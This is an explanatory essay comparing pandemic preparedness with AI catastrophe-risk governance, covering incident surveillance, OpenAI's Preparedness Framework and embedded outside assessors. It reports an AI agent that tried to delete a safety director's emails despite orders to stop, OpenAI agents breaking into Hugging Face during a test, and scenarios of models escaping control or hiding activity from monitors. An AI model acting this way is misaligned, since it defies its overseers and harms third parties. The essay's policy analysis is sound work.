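# Pandemic preparedness as a policy template for AI catastrophe risk

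## What pandemic preparedness is and how it came to be proposed for AI

Pandemic preparedness is the work that governments and international bodies do before a dangerous disease spreads, so that they can spot it early and limit the harm. It relies on laboratories that look for new infections, laws that require countries to report outbreaks, stocks of medicine, emergency plans, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. Since about 2023, researchers and officials in several countries have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that AI could also cause a sudden emergency that crosses borders.

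The emergency that advocates of AI preparedness fear most is an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death caused by AI or a lasting loss of human control over events. Authors set different thresholds. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set theirs at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, the level of a major natural disaster. Others mean human extinction. Writers use "catastrophe" for all of these, although a plan for fifty deaths would look very different from a plan for the end of human control.

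Most of the worry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways such a model could lead to catastrophe. It could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or it could evade its developers, acquire resources and copy itself. The second danger is usually called loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system.

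### Prevention, preparedness and response

Bird flu helps distinguish three things that discussions of AI tend to confuse. Influenza viruses circulate in wild birds and poultry and occasionally infect people. The first of the three, prevention at the source, means stopping a human pandemic strain from arising. Veterinary services kill infected flocks, vaccinate healthy ones and keep live birds out of crowded markets so that the virus has fewer chances to adapt to people.

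Preparedness is the work health ministries do in case prevention fails. They stockpile antiviral drugs, arrange for a prototype vaccine that factories can adapt, write a plan for who may close schools, and run an exercise to test the plan. Response begins once the virus is passing from person to person. Officials then trace contacts, isolate the sick, hand out the drugs and order the vaccine in bulk.

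People probably confuse preparedness with prevention because both happen before the disaster. But an excellent plan or a stock of antivirals does not make a flu pandemic less likely. A country can also prepare well for the wrong disease. Influenza topped the United Kingdom's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, and the preparations made no allowance for people who spread a virus without symptoms, as many people with COVID-19 did.

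The health system that writers on AI want to borrow from has six main parts. Surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data on disease to guide action. A reporting duty in the International Health Regulations (IHR) requires the states that accepted them to tell the WHO about health threats that may cross borders. An international alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern", allows the head of the WHO to alert every government at once. National plans set out who does what inside each country, and with which powers and supplies. The WHO gathers the reports, advises governments and coordinates help. The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, adds commitments on prevention, preparedness and response, though countries have not yet finished its annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from them.

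Pandemic preparedness has not succeeded well enough for other fields to simply copy it. In *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues judge the world's response to pandemic threats still inadequate after COVID-19. They describe a continuing cycle of "panic and neglect" in which the lessons of an outbreak do not lead to sustained investment.

### Ranking AI with pandemics, and copying the institutions

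The best-known comparison between AI and pandemics dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some professors who study pandemics. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The Center explained on the statement's web page, *Statement on AI Risk*, that it kept the text short to open up discussion and to make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

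The statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that everyone already takes seriously. It implies nothing about how AI behaves or who should manage it, since governments manage pandemics and nuclear weapons in very different ways. Someone could accept the ranking and still think the WHO is a hopeless model for AI.

People can also apply public health methods to AI without taking a view on whether it could cause extinction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies disease surveillance methods to self-driving-car accidents and deepfake fraud, which few people would consider as serious as a pandemic. So claims about how grave the risk is and claims about which institutions to copy need separate arguments. The discussion below is about copying institutions.

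In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI risks "don't catch us off guard". He may have been right about the public, but governments already knew about the risk of a pandemic, as the British risk register shows, and COVID-19 still caught them unprepared. Hendrycks cited nuclear war, rather than pandemics, as his example of successful cooperation.

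### How the template reached AI policy

Public health had only a small place in the institutional proposals at first. In December 2023 the UN AI Advisory Body, which advises the Secretary-General, published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report lists seven functions that international AI governance should perform, one of which is to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. In a single sentence, the panel suggested that the reporting take inspiration from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the WHO's disease surveillance. It did not list the WHO among the eleven bodies it said it had reviewed for lessons. It also thought no existing model would be suitable to copy exactly, because AI has so many users and uses.

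Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argued for pandemic preparedness as a model for AI policy in a 2024 essay, *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review. He started from a gap in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The order required federal departments to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models but didn't specify what to do if a test found one. If the Department of Energy discovered that a new model could help people develop novel weapons of mass destruction, Wasil wrote, the government would have to plan its response in a hurry while carrying it out.

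Pandemic officials had already faced this problem. Wasil proposed borrowing several features of the White House office that Congress created for pandemics: a remit wide enough to cover any threat that individual departments would miss, a duty to clarify who is responsible for what, advice on international cooperation, regular drills, and direct access to the President. In one drill he imagined, a whistleblower reports that a model already in public use can be used to design a new biological weapon, and there is little time before the technique becomes widely known.

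The essay is fairly candid about where the comparison holds. In both fields, on Wasil's account, governments need to look for threats of every kind, get their agencies to work together, write and test plans in advance, and act fast from the top. Against this he set several differences:

- Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models, which remain "black boxes" even to specialists.
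- Many of the most worrying AI risks come from systems that nobody has built yet.
- Dangerous biological research takes place under regulation in verified facilities, whereas technology companies with a "move fast and break things" culture develop the most powerful AI.
- Biological threats all involve biological agents. AI emergencies range from a terrorist's misuse of a model to a foreign adversary's unsafe system to an AI that escapes control.

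The likenesses all concern what a government needs in a crisis, and would hold just as well for earthquakes or terrorism, while the differences all concern the hazard itself or the industry that produces it. Wasil therefore makes a good case for having an AI emergency office, but a weaker one for basing its design on pandemic preparedness in particular. Of the four differences, the one about laboratories seems to weaken his case most. If he is right about how biology is regulated, the pandemic office supplements rules that already restrict dangerous research, whereas an AI office in 2024 would have had very few such rules to build on.

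That July, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) broadened the argument in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, drawing on counter-terrorism and cybersecurity as well as pandemic preparedness. They consider three scenarios: an AI system escapes control after its developer lets it automate AI research, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they ask how the US government would notice and what it could do. They make ten recommendations, including hotlines for people inside AI companies, resident inspectors and drills. They define emergency preparedness to include efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" emergencies, whereas the bird-flu definitions treat prevention as separate from preparedness.

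A more prominent document stretches the word "preparedness" in the same way. From 6 to 8 September 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists three proposals they agreed on, the first of which is "emergency preparedness". Gardels printed the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists want an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger action. They also want experts and authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. In time, the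 body could enforce its standards, for instance by making market access depend on compliance.

The scientists shared a vocabulary with pandemic planners. Their stated aim was to "prepare to avert" catastrophic risks, and incident reports and contingency plans have clear counterparts in public health. But the recommendations mention neither pandemics nor the WHO, and Gardels compared the meeting to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Their statement should probably not be read as an endorsement of the health model.

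Chinese officials linked AI to disease more explicitly. Zhang and colleagues report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as events to monitor and prevent. On 25 April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to build "systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about chips, self-reliance and industrial policy, so the speech was not mainly about catastrophe. Still, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, found the wording much more specific than earlier official calls for AI supervision or "forward-looking" risk prevention.

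Zhang and colleagues used this opening to recommend that China require frontier safety policies, the plans AI developers publish to tie dangerous model capabilities to specified safeguards. They call this preparedness, but their proposal is mostly about prevention. Drawing an analogy with fire, they say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Their usage is natural in China, where the emergency law puts "prevention and preparedness" in a single phase.

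By late 2025 some authors were citing the IHR by name. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents the WHO and the IHR as a reference for sharing information about AI risks, warning early and intervening quickly across borders. It comes from a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It surveys five fields: public health, nuclear safety, climate change, trade, and aviation and shipping. It concludes, much as the UN panel had, that none of these models can simply be copied for AI, because AI's risks spill over more widely and have less clear boundaries.

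In 2026 several papers went further and borrowed particular mechanisms. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies focus almost entirely on prevention, and that even 99 per cent reliable prevention would be unlikely to contain every failure. Mengesha argues that the policies lack agreements, made before a crisis, about who will notify whom and what each party will do, and takes nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure protection as models for them. These agreements would add to prevention, which Mengesha accepts is still the best investment against existential risk. Mengesha also names obstacles to copying the models: AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a disease outbreak, a crisis may move too fast for institutions to learn as it unfolds, and the older regimes had decades to build trust.

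Abraham and colleagues adapted the phases health agencies use to describe an epidemic. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrowed the IHR's short list of diseases that countries must always report, and proposed an equivalent list for AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues used the British flu plan as a warning, and urged governments to ask which abilities they would need across many different AI scenarios before committing to the most likely one. All three papers came out of one programme, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and Mengesha worked on two of the four papers from 2026, so the field drawing on the health model is smaller than it may look.

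Mengesha also writes of "inevitable failures", a phrase that would hardly stand out in health planning, because new viruses keep crossing from animals to people and nobody expects to stop them. A frontier model, however, exists only because a company decided to build it. Wasil and colleagues stress that their scenarios need only be plausible, and that planning for one does not mean predicting it. But if governments copy institutions that were developed for a hazard they could never eliminate, they may also adopt the assumption that the disaster will come.

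## How disease surveillance works and what AI incident databases can copy

Health agencies see only part of any outbreak. Most people who catch a respiratory virus stay at home. Doctors test only a few of the people they see, and the results reach the health ministry days or weeks later. Surveillance largely means using those few results to estimate what is happening in the population. Researchers who track AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or helped to cause harm, have similarly incomplete records, and some want to borrow these techniques.

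### From scattered reports to a picture of an outbreak

Routine case reports supply most of the data. A health ministry publishes a list of diseases and defines what counts as a case of each. Doctors and laboratories report every patient who meets the definition, and local health offices add up the reports and send them on. A shared definition is essential because case counts from a district that includes every cough can't be compared with counts from one that includes only positive tests.

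Case reports are slow, and they miss diseases not yet on the list, so agencies also scan news and rumours. A local newspaper may write about a full hospital ward or a farm of dead chickens before any laboratory has a result. The WHO's system for this uses AI to search thousands of public sources a day, and more than 125 countries use it, according to the announcement in allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026). Many rumours turn out not to be outbreaks, so somebody still has to call the hospital to check.

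Both methods depend on somebody noticing that people are ill, but wastewater testing does not. People infected with some viruses shed genetic material into the sewers whether or not they feel sick, and a laboratory that regularly tests the wastewater can detect it. The results give only a rough idea of how many people have the virus. But the laboratory takes the same sample however much news coverage the disease gets, so media attention can't easily produce a false rise. Some countries also ask selected clinics to swab a share of their patients with flu-like symptoms.

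An outbreak is easiest to contain while it is small. On 12 October 2026 the WHO (2026) launched a five-year strategy that aims for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. The 24 hours presumably start at the first visible sign, since an infected person may have no symptoms for days.

Statisticians have to correct the latest case counts, which tend to be too low because many reports haven't arrived yet. If 60 per cent of past cases reached the ministry within two weeks, statisticians can divide the number received after two weeks by 0.6 to estimate the eventual total. They call this nowcasting, and it works as long as the delays stay roughly the same.

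They also divide the count by an exposure denominator, the number of people at risk or the amount of use that could have led to harm. Three hundred cases is a much higher rate in a small town than in a capital city. For cars, the usual denominator is miles driven.

Officials can then place the outbreak in a phase, such as emergence, acceleration, peak, decline or a steady "endemic" level. The categories are deliberately crude. Abraham and colleagues, who adapted them for AI incidents, point out that governments had to act during COVID-19 on data too poor for precise real-time estimates. A minister deciding whether to open more wards mainly needs to know whether cases are rising fast.

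### How a raw count misleads

An invented example shows what the two corrections do. Suppose an AI tutoring app had 10 million sessions last year and 100 harmful events, all of which have since been reported. This year use has tripled to 30 million sessions, and users have reported 200 harmful events. Past reporting delays suggest that these are only 60 per cent of the events that have happened.

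| Method | Last year | This year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | 100 | 200 | up 100% |
| Corrected for delay only | 100 | 333 | up 233% |
| Divided by use only (per 10 million sessions) | 100 | 67 | down 33% |
| Both corrections (per 10 million sessions) | 100 | 111 | up 11% |

A journalist using only the raw count would write that the danger had doubled. If the company divided by use but ignored late reports, it could claim that its app had become a third safer. With both corrections, each session has become slightly more dangerous, but this result depends on users having reported 60 per cent of the events so far. If they have reported 70 per cent, the rate is 95, a fall of 5 per cent. A regulator planning help for victims also needs the total number of events, which is about 333 if 60 per cent have been reported.

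### Who reports AI incidents, and what they miss

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a published report of harm involving AI, and its editors decide what to include. Most of the top contributors come from civil society, as Wei and Heim noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and neither industry nor government supports the database as much as both support incident reporting in, for example, dam safety. The database had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed Incident 1697 in late September. That makes roughly 1,700 incidents, collected worldwide over several years.

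The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It is about ten times as large, with about 17,000 entries in mid-September 2026. Software scans the news, groups articles about the same event and labels each group.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the two projects count. The OECD's total includes "hazards", which are events that have caused no harm but that somebody thinks plausibly could. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, the OECD's software logged the news as a hazard, apparently twice. A health agency would not count a speech about flu as a case of flu. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The amount of AI news is a rough denominator, but it measures what journalists write about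 and is a poor guide to how much people use AI.

Many harms never reach either collection. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel with four stages: somebody has to recognise that AI caused the harm, somebody has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Losses compound, so if half the incidents reaching each stage got through (an invented figure), the database would hold one in sixteen. A chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral in the United States gets through more easily than an algorithmic bias case that ends up in court.

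The record is also skewed toward English-language reports and well-known companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database receives only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and that almost all of those it receives come from English-language outlets. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. In its data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Worse products could explain this, but so could hundreds of millions of users and a great deal of press attention.

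Other industries do much better at reporting incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, through one main reporting system and at least ten smaller ones. Nobody can give a similar percentage for AI incidents in general, because there is no fuller record to check the databases against.

People nevertheless treat the counts as trends. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. The figures came from the AI Incident Database, whose count depends heavily on how hard its editors look. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from 109 in Atherton's May roundup. But the later batch includes a cluster from Kosovo that Atherton found by working backwards through the local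 press after seeing reports of fake election videos there. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Searches like this also undermine delay correction, which relies on a stable pattern of delays. The database's "Reporting Lag" page helps by showing the gap between each incident and its first news report. But the delay between that report and the database entry depends on what an editor happens to be researching. In mid-2026, for example, the database added an incident from February 2023, when Google failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before an earthquake in Turkey.

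A better denominator is also hard to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, combines the database with figures from OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that incidents are declining relative to AI use. The paper describes weaknesses in this estimate. A company that invests more in catching abuse will ban more accounts, much as a country that tests more people finds more infections, and this would hide some of the decline. But journalists may lose interest in AI failures as they become routine, which would make AI look safer than it is.

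Of the surveillance methods health agencies use, the AI field has news scanning and not much else. Routine case reports would probably require laws that make companies report. The closest equivalent to wastewater testing might be regularly checking a random sample of chatbot conversations for signs of harm, whether or not anyone has complained. Only the companies hold those conversations, and reading them would raise privacy problems.

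### Testing the methods on cars and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues tried to find out how far the health methods could go with the data that exist. Their aim was to say what phase a given type of AI harm had reached, and they defined six:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody was able to detect one.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
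3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents settle at a persistently high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

A harm can also move back to an earlier phase, for instance when a safeguard stops working. Governments might base their response on the phase, just monitoring a harm in the first two phases and sending investigators at once when one is expanding rapidly or has become endemic without controls.

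To assign phases, the paper corrects monthly counts from the AI Incident Database for reporting delay and, where possible, divides them by exposure. It also tries to adjust for media attention, using Google search data in the deepfake case. It then runs algorithms that look for lasting shifts in the adjusted counts.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an AI incident database against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to declare the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 news reports. It had none in 57 per cent of the months. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but a delay curve fitted to the data implies a median closer to 17, so a few very late reports probably account for much of the average.

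Monthly incident counts in the database correlated only weakly with monthly collision counts in California's files (0.12), and shifting one series by a few months to allow for delays in news coverage hardly helped. Sorting each month into a phase, once with each record, gave matching phases 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how well two classifications agree. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It is calculated by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or about 0.062. Anyone who relied on the database would have learned almost nothing about the phase that California's collision reports implied.

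Some of this disagreement was inevitable, because the database had no incident in 46 of the months compared, while California recorded at least one collision in every month. More than half of the months therefore could not have matched. The records also cover different events, since California asks for a report of every collision and the press covers only the newsworthy ones. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74. Sean McGregor, one of the paper's authors, introduced the database to other researchers in a 2021 paper, so he had little reason to make it look bad.

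News coverage can raise measured risk even when collisions fall. The robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California's files fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but measured risk in the media-based series rose slightly because the suspension was widely reported.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The paper suggests that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, accounts for the incidents. That may be right, but the fall was small enough to be chance, and the rate was calculated by dividing incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

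Abraham and colleagues then asked what people who know the industry could learn from the same database. They set aside Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising the car, and read the remaining reports for signs of new services. The dates that stood out were Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They say this method identified two of the turning points in the official data that mattered most for policy.

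The evidence for expert judgement is much weaker than the evidence against the algorithms. The researchers did the expert reading themselves, without a panel, and already knew what had happened. They also assumed that companies would seldom let their cars become more dangerous, because that would be bad for business. That is often true, but surveillance exists partly to catch the exceptions. The researchers concede that their reading found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

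Deepfakes, the second case, have no official record. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To measure exposure, the study counted "stars" (roughly, bookmarks) on eight popular deepfake tools on the software-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. After adjustment for exposure and Google searches, the data showed a break in March 2022, and risk then stayed a modest 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run average for 43 months. Raw incident counts didn't surge until 2023, so the adjusted series seemed to give almost a year's warning.

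The finding that risk rose and stayed up survives most of the paper's checks, but the date of the rise is less certain. Changing how quickly old tools lose weight moved the main break to September 2021 or February 2022. The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023. Stars are also a poor measure of use, since a scammer with a commercial app leaves none. In 2025 the database recorded more deepfake incidents a month than ever, yet the adjusted risk fell back almost to average because stars had grown as well. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether deepfakes had become less risky or stars had just grown faster than incidents.

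Choosing the phase required judgement. Strictly applied, the six-phase rules put deepfakes since March 2022 in "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure was reducing the risk at its root. Governments also can't tell from the phase alone which responses are possible. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests almost at once, whereas nobody can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times.

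In the conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues describe the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it". Public demand for a simple verdict makes that harder. In February 2026, Atherton's roundup on the database's blog said that deepfake fraud had become a default business model. Four days later, Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale that ended "study finds", though there had been no study, only a well-informed person's opinion.

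### Harms with no earlier cases

All of these methods need harms that happen repeatedly and that someone can observe, such as robotaxi collisions and deepfake scams. An AI catastrophe might have no earlier cases to count.

Abraham and colleagues write that serious incidents may have milder forerunners, so a habit of responding quickly when a type of incident expands could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some possible forerunners are already on record. In one entry in the AI Incident Database, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a safety director at Meta despite her commands to stop. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of worrying behaviour by AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Investigators can learn a lot about how a system fails from such events.

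It is hard to estimate catastrophic risk from AI incident records. With a known disease, officials can predict deaths from cases because they have seen what share of patients die. Nobody knows what share of disobedient AI agents would go on to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can work it out from records that contain no catastrophes. The existing data also measure severity poorly. In the study's main analysis, an early demonstration video counts as much as a fraud worth millions.

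Ten years without a disaster isn't enough to confidently rule out an annual risk as high as 26 per cent. At that level of risk, about one ten-year period in twenty would still pass without a disaster. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is hard to believe when developers release more capable models every few months.

Health surveillance also relies on outbreaks starting small and growing slowly. A 24-hour target makes sense for a virus that takes weeks to cross a country. It would help with a new disease designed with AI, which would spread like any other. It would help much less with an AI system that copied itself across the internet in an afternoon or hid what it was doing.

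Very slow harms also go uncounted. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. If people gradually lost control of AI by handing over one decision after another, there might never be an incident to report.

Abraham and colleagues describe their first phase as an absence of evidence. If a catastrophe had no precursors, that phase would still apply the day before it happened, so officials who want earlier warning would have to test the models directly.

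## Watching for dangerous AI before it does harm

Health agencies also look for dangerous pathogens where nobody has fallen ill. Vets swab healthy poultry, some airports test wastewater from arriving aircraft, and inspectors visit laboratories that store deadly viruses. A positive result from a chicken farm can give a health ministry time to prepare for possible human cases.

The AI equivalent is to test a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Testers might check whether it can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. If it can, the developer should add safeguards or delay the release. Zhang and colleagues place such tests in the "monitoring and early warning" phase of China's emergency system. Unlike incident databases, these tests don't depend on past incidents, so they could in principle give warning of a harm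 that has never happened.

### How OpenAI decides that a model is dangerous

Most leading developers have a frontier safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is useful to examine because OpenAI has had to apply the framework's highest threshold. The current version dates from 15 April 2025, though OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Despite its name, it mostly concerns prevention.

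OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each kind of ability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
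| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

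OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Experts may then try to misuse the model themselves or run laboratory trials. They test a version that hardly ever refuses requests, because a determined attacker might find a way round the refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Like a traveller's negative test for an infection, a clean result can go out of date, because people may later find better ways to use the same model.

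OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity. A model that reaches High in any of the three areas also needs strong security against theft and intrusion. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or their delegate appoints the panel, makes the final decision and can act without the panel's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. So nobody outside OpenAI has to agree before it releases a dangerous model. It is also unclear how many of the staff behind this process remain. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI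 had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but that OpenAI disputes this.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a Critical model in those circumstances. To address the worry about a race to the bottom, OpenAI requires itself to announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

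### The first model to reach Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave the evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that test, using two previously unknown flaws in the process. In a separate assessment by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file.

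OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days after concluding that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

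This largely worked as an early warning. OpenAI knew about the danger almost four weeks before the public got the model, and used the time to delay parts of the training and strengthen the safeguards. But it had not worked out beforehand what a Critical model would need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this gap in 2025. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. It is debatable whether that amounts to the halt it had promised. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it judged Astra by the 2025 definitions.

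A warning before release also does not address dangers that arise inside the company. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. The closest parallel in public health is a laboratory leak, in which research on a pathogen allows it to escape.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's new monitoring. Software now checks the internal activity of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools.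 For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers, which is a large overhead.

In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and argued that developers should have to document the risks before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The warning would then come during training rather than just before release.

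### Interviews, hotlines and resident inspectors

A government that relies on a company's own tests may never learn that the company has ignored the results. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed three ways for the US government to find out from people inside the company.

Officials would regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies, as they do in aviation and nuclear security. An employee might mention that AI now does most of the company's research, which would be important to know even if nobody had broken a rule.

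The government would also run a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, some employees expect their managers to let a dangerous system conduct its own research. They might have warned the government, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. A hotline can't replace the interviews, because it helps only if somebody decides to call. OpenAI lets employees report breaches of its framework and ask for summaries of test results, but the company investigates those reports itself.

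The most ambitious proposal was to place government auditors inside AI companies, with privileged access to information that matters for national security. The model was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at the country's nuclear power plants, where operators have to let them in.

### The assessors who arrived in 2026

Two years later, outside assessors began working inside AI companies at the companies' invitation. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to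 publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation examines an agreed subject and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

In its part of the programme, Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Six of its staff will spend four months looking at training, tests and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI put on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

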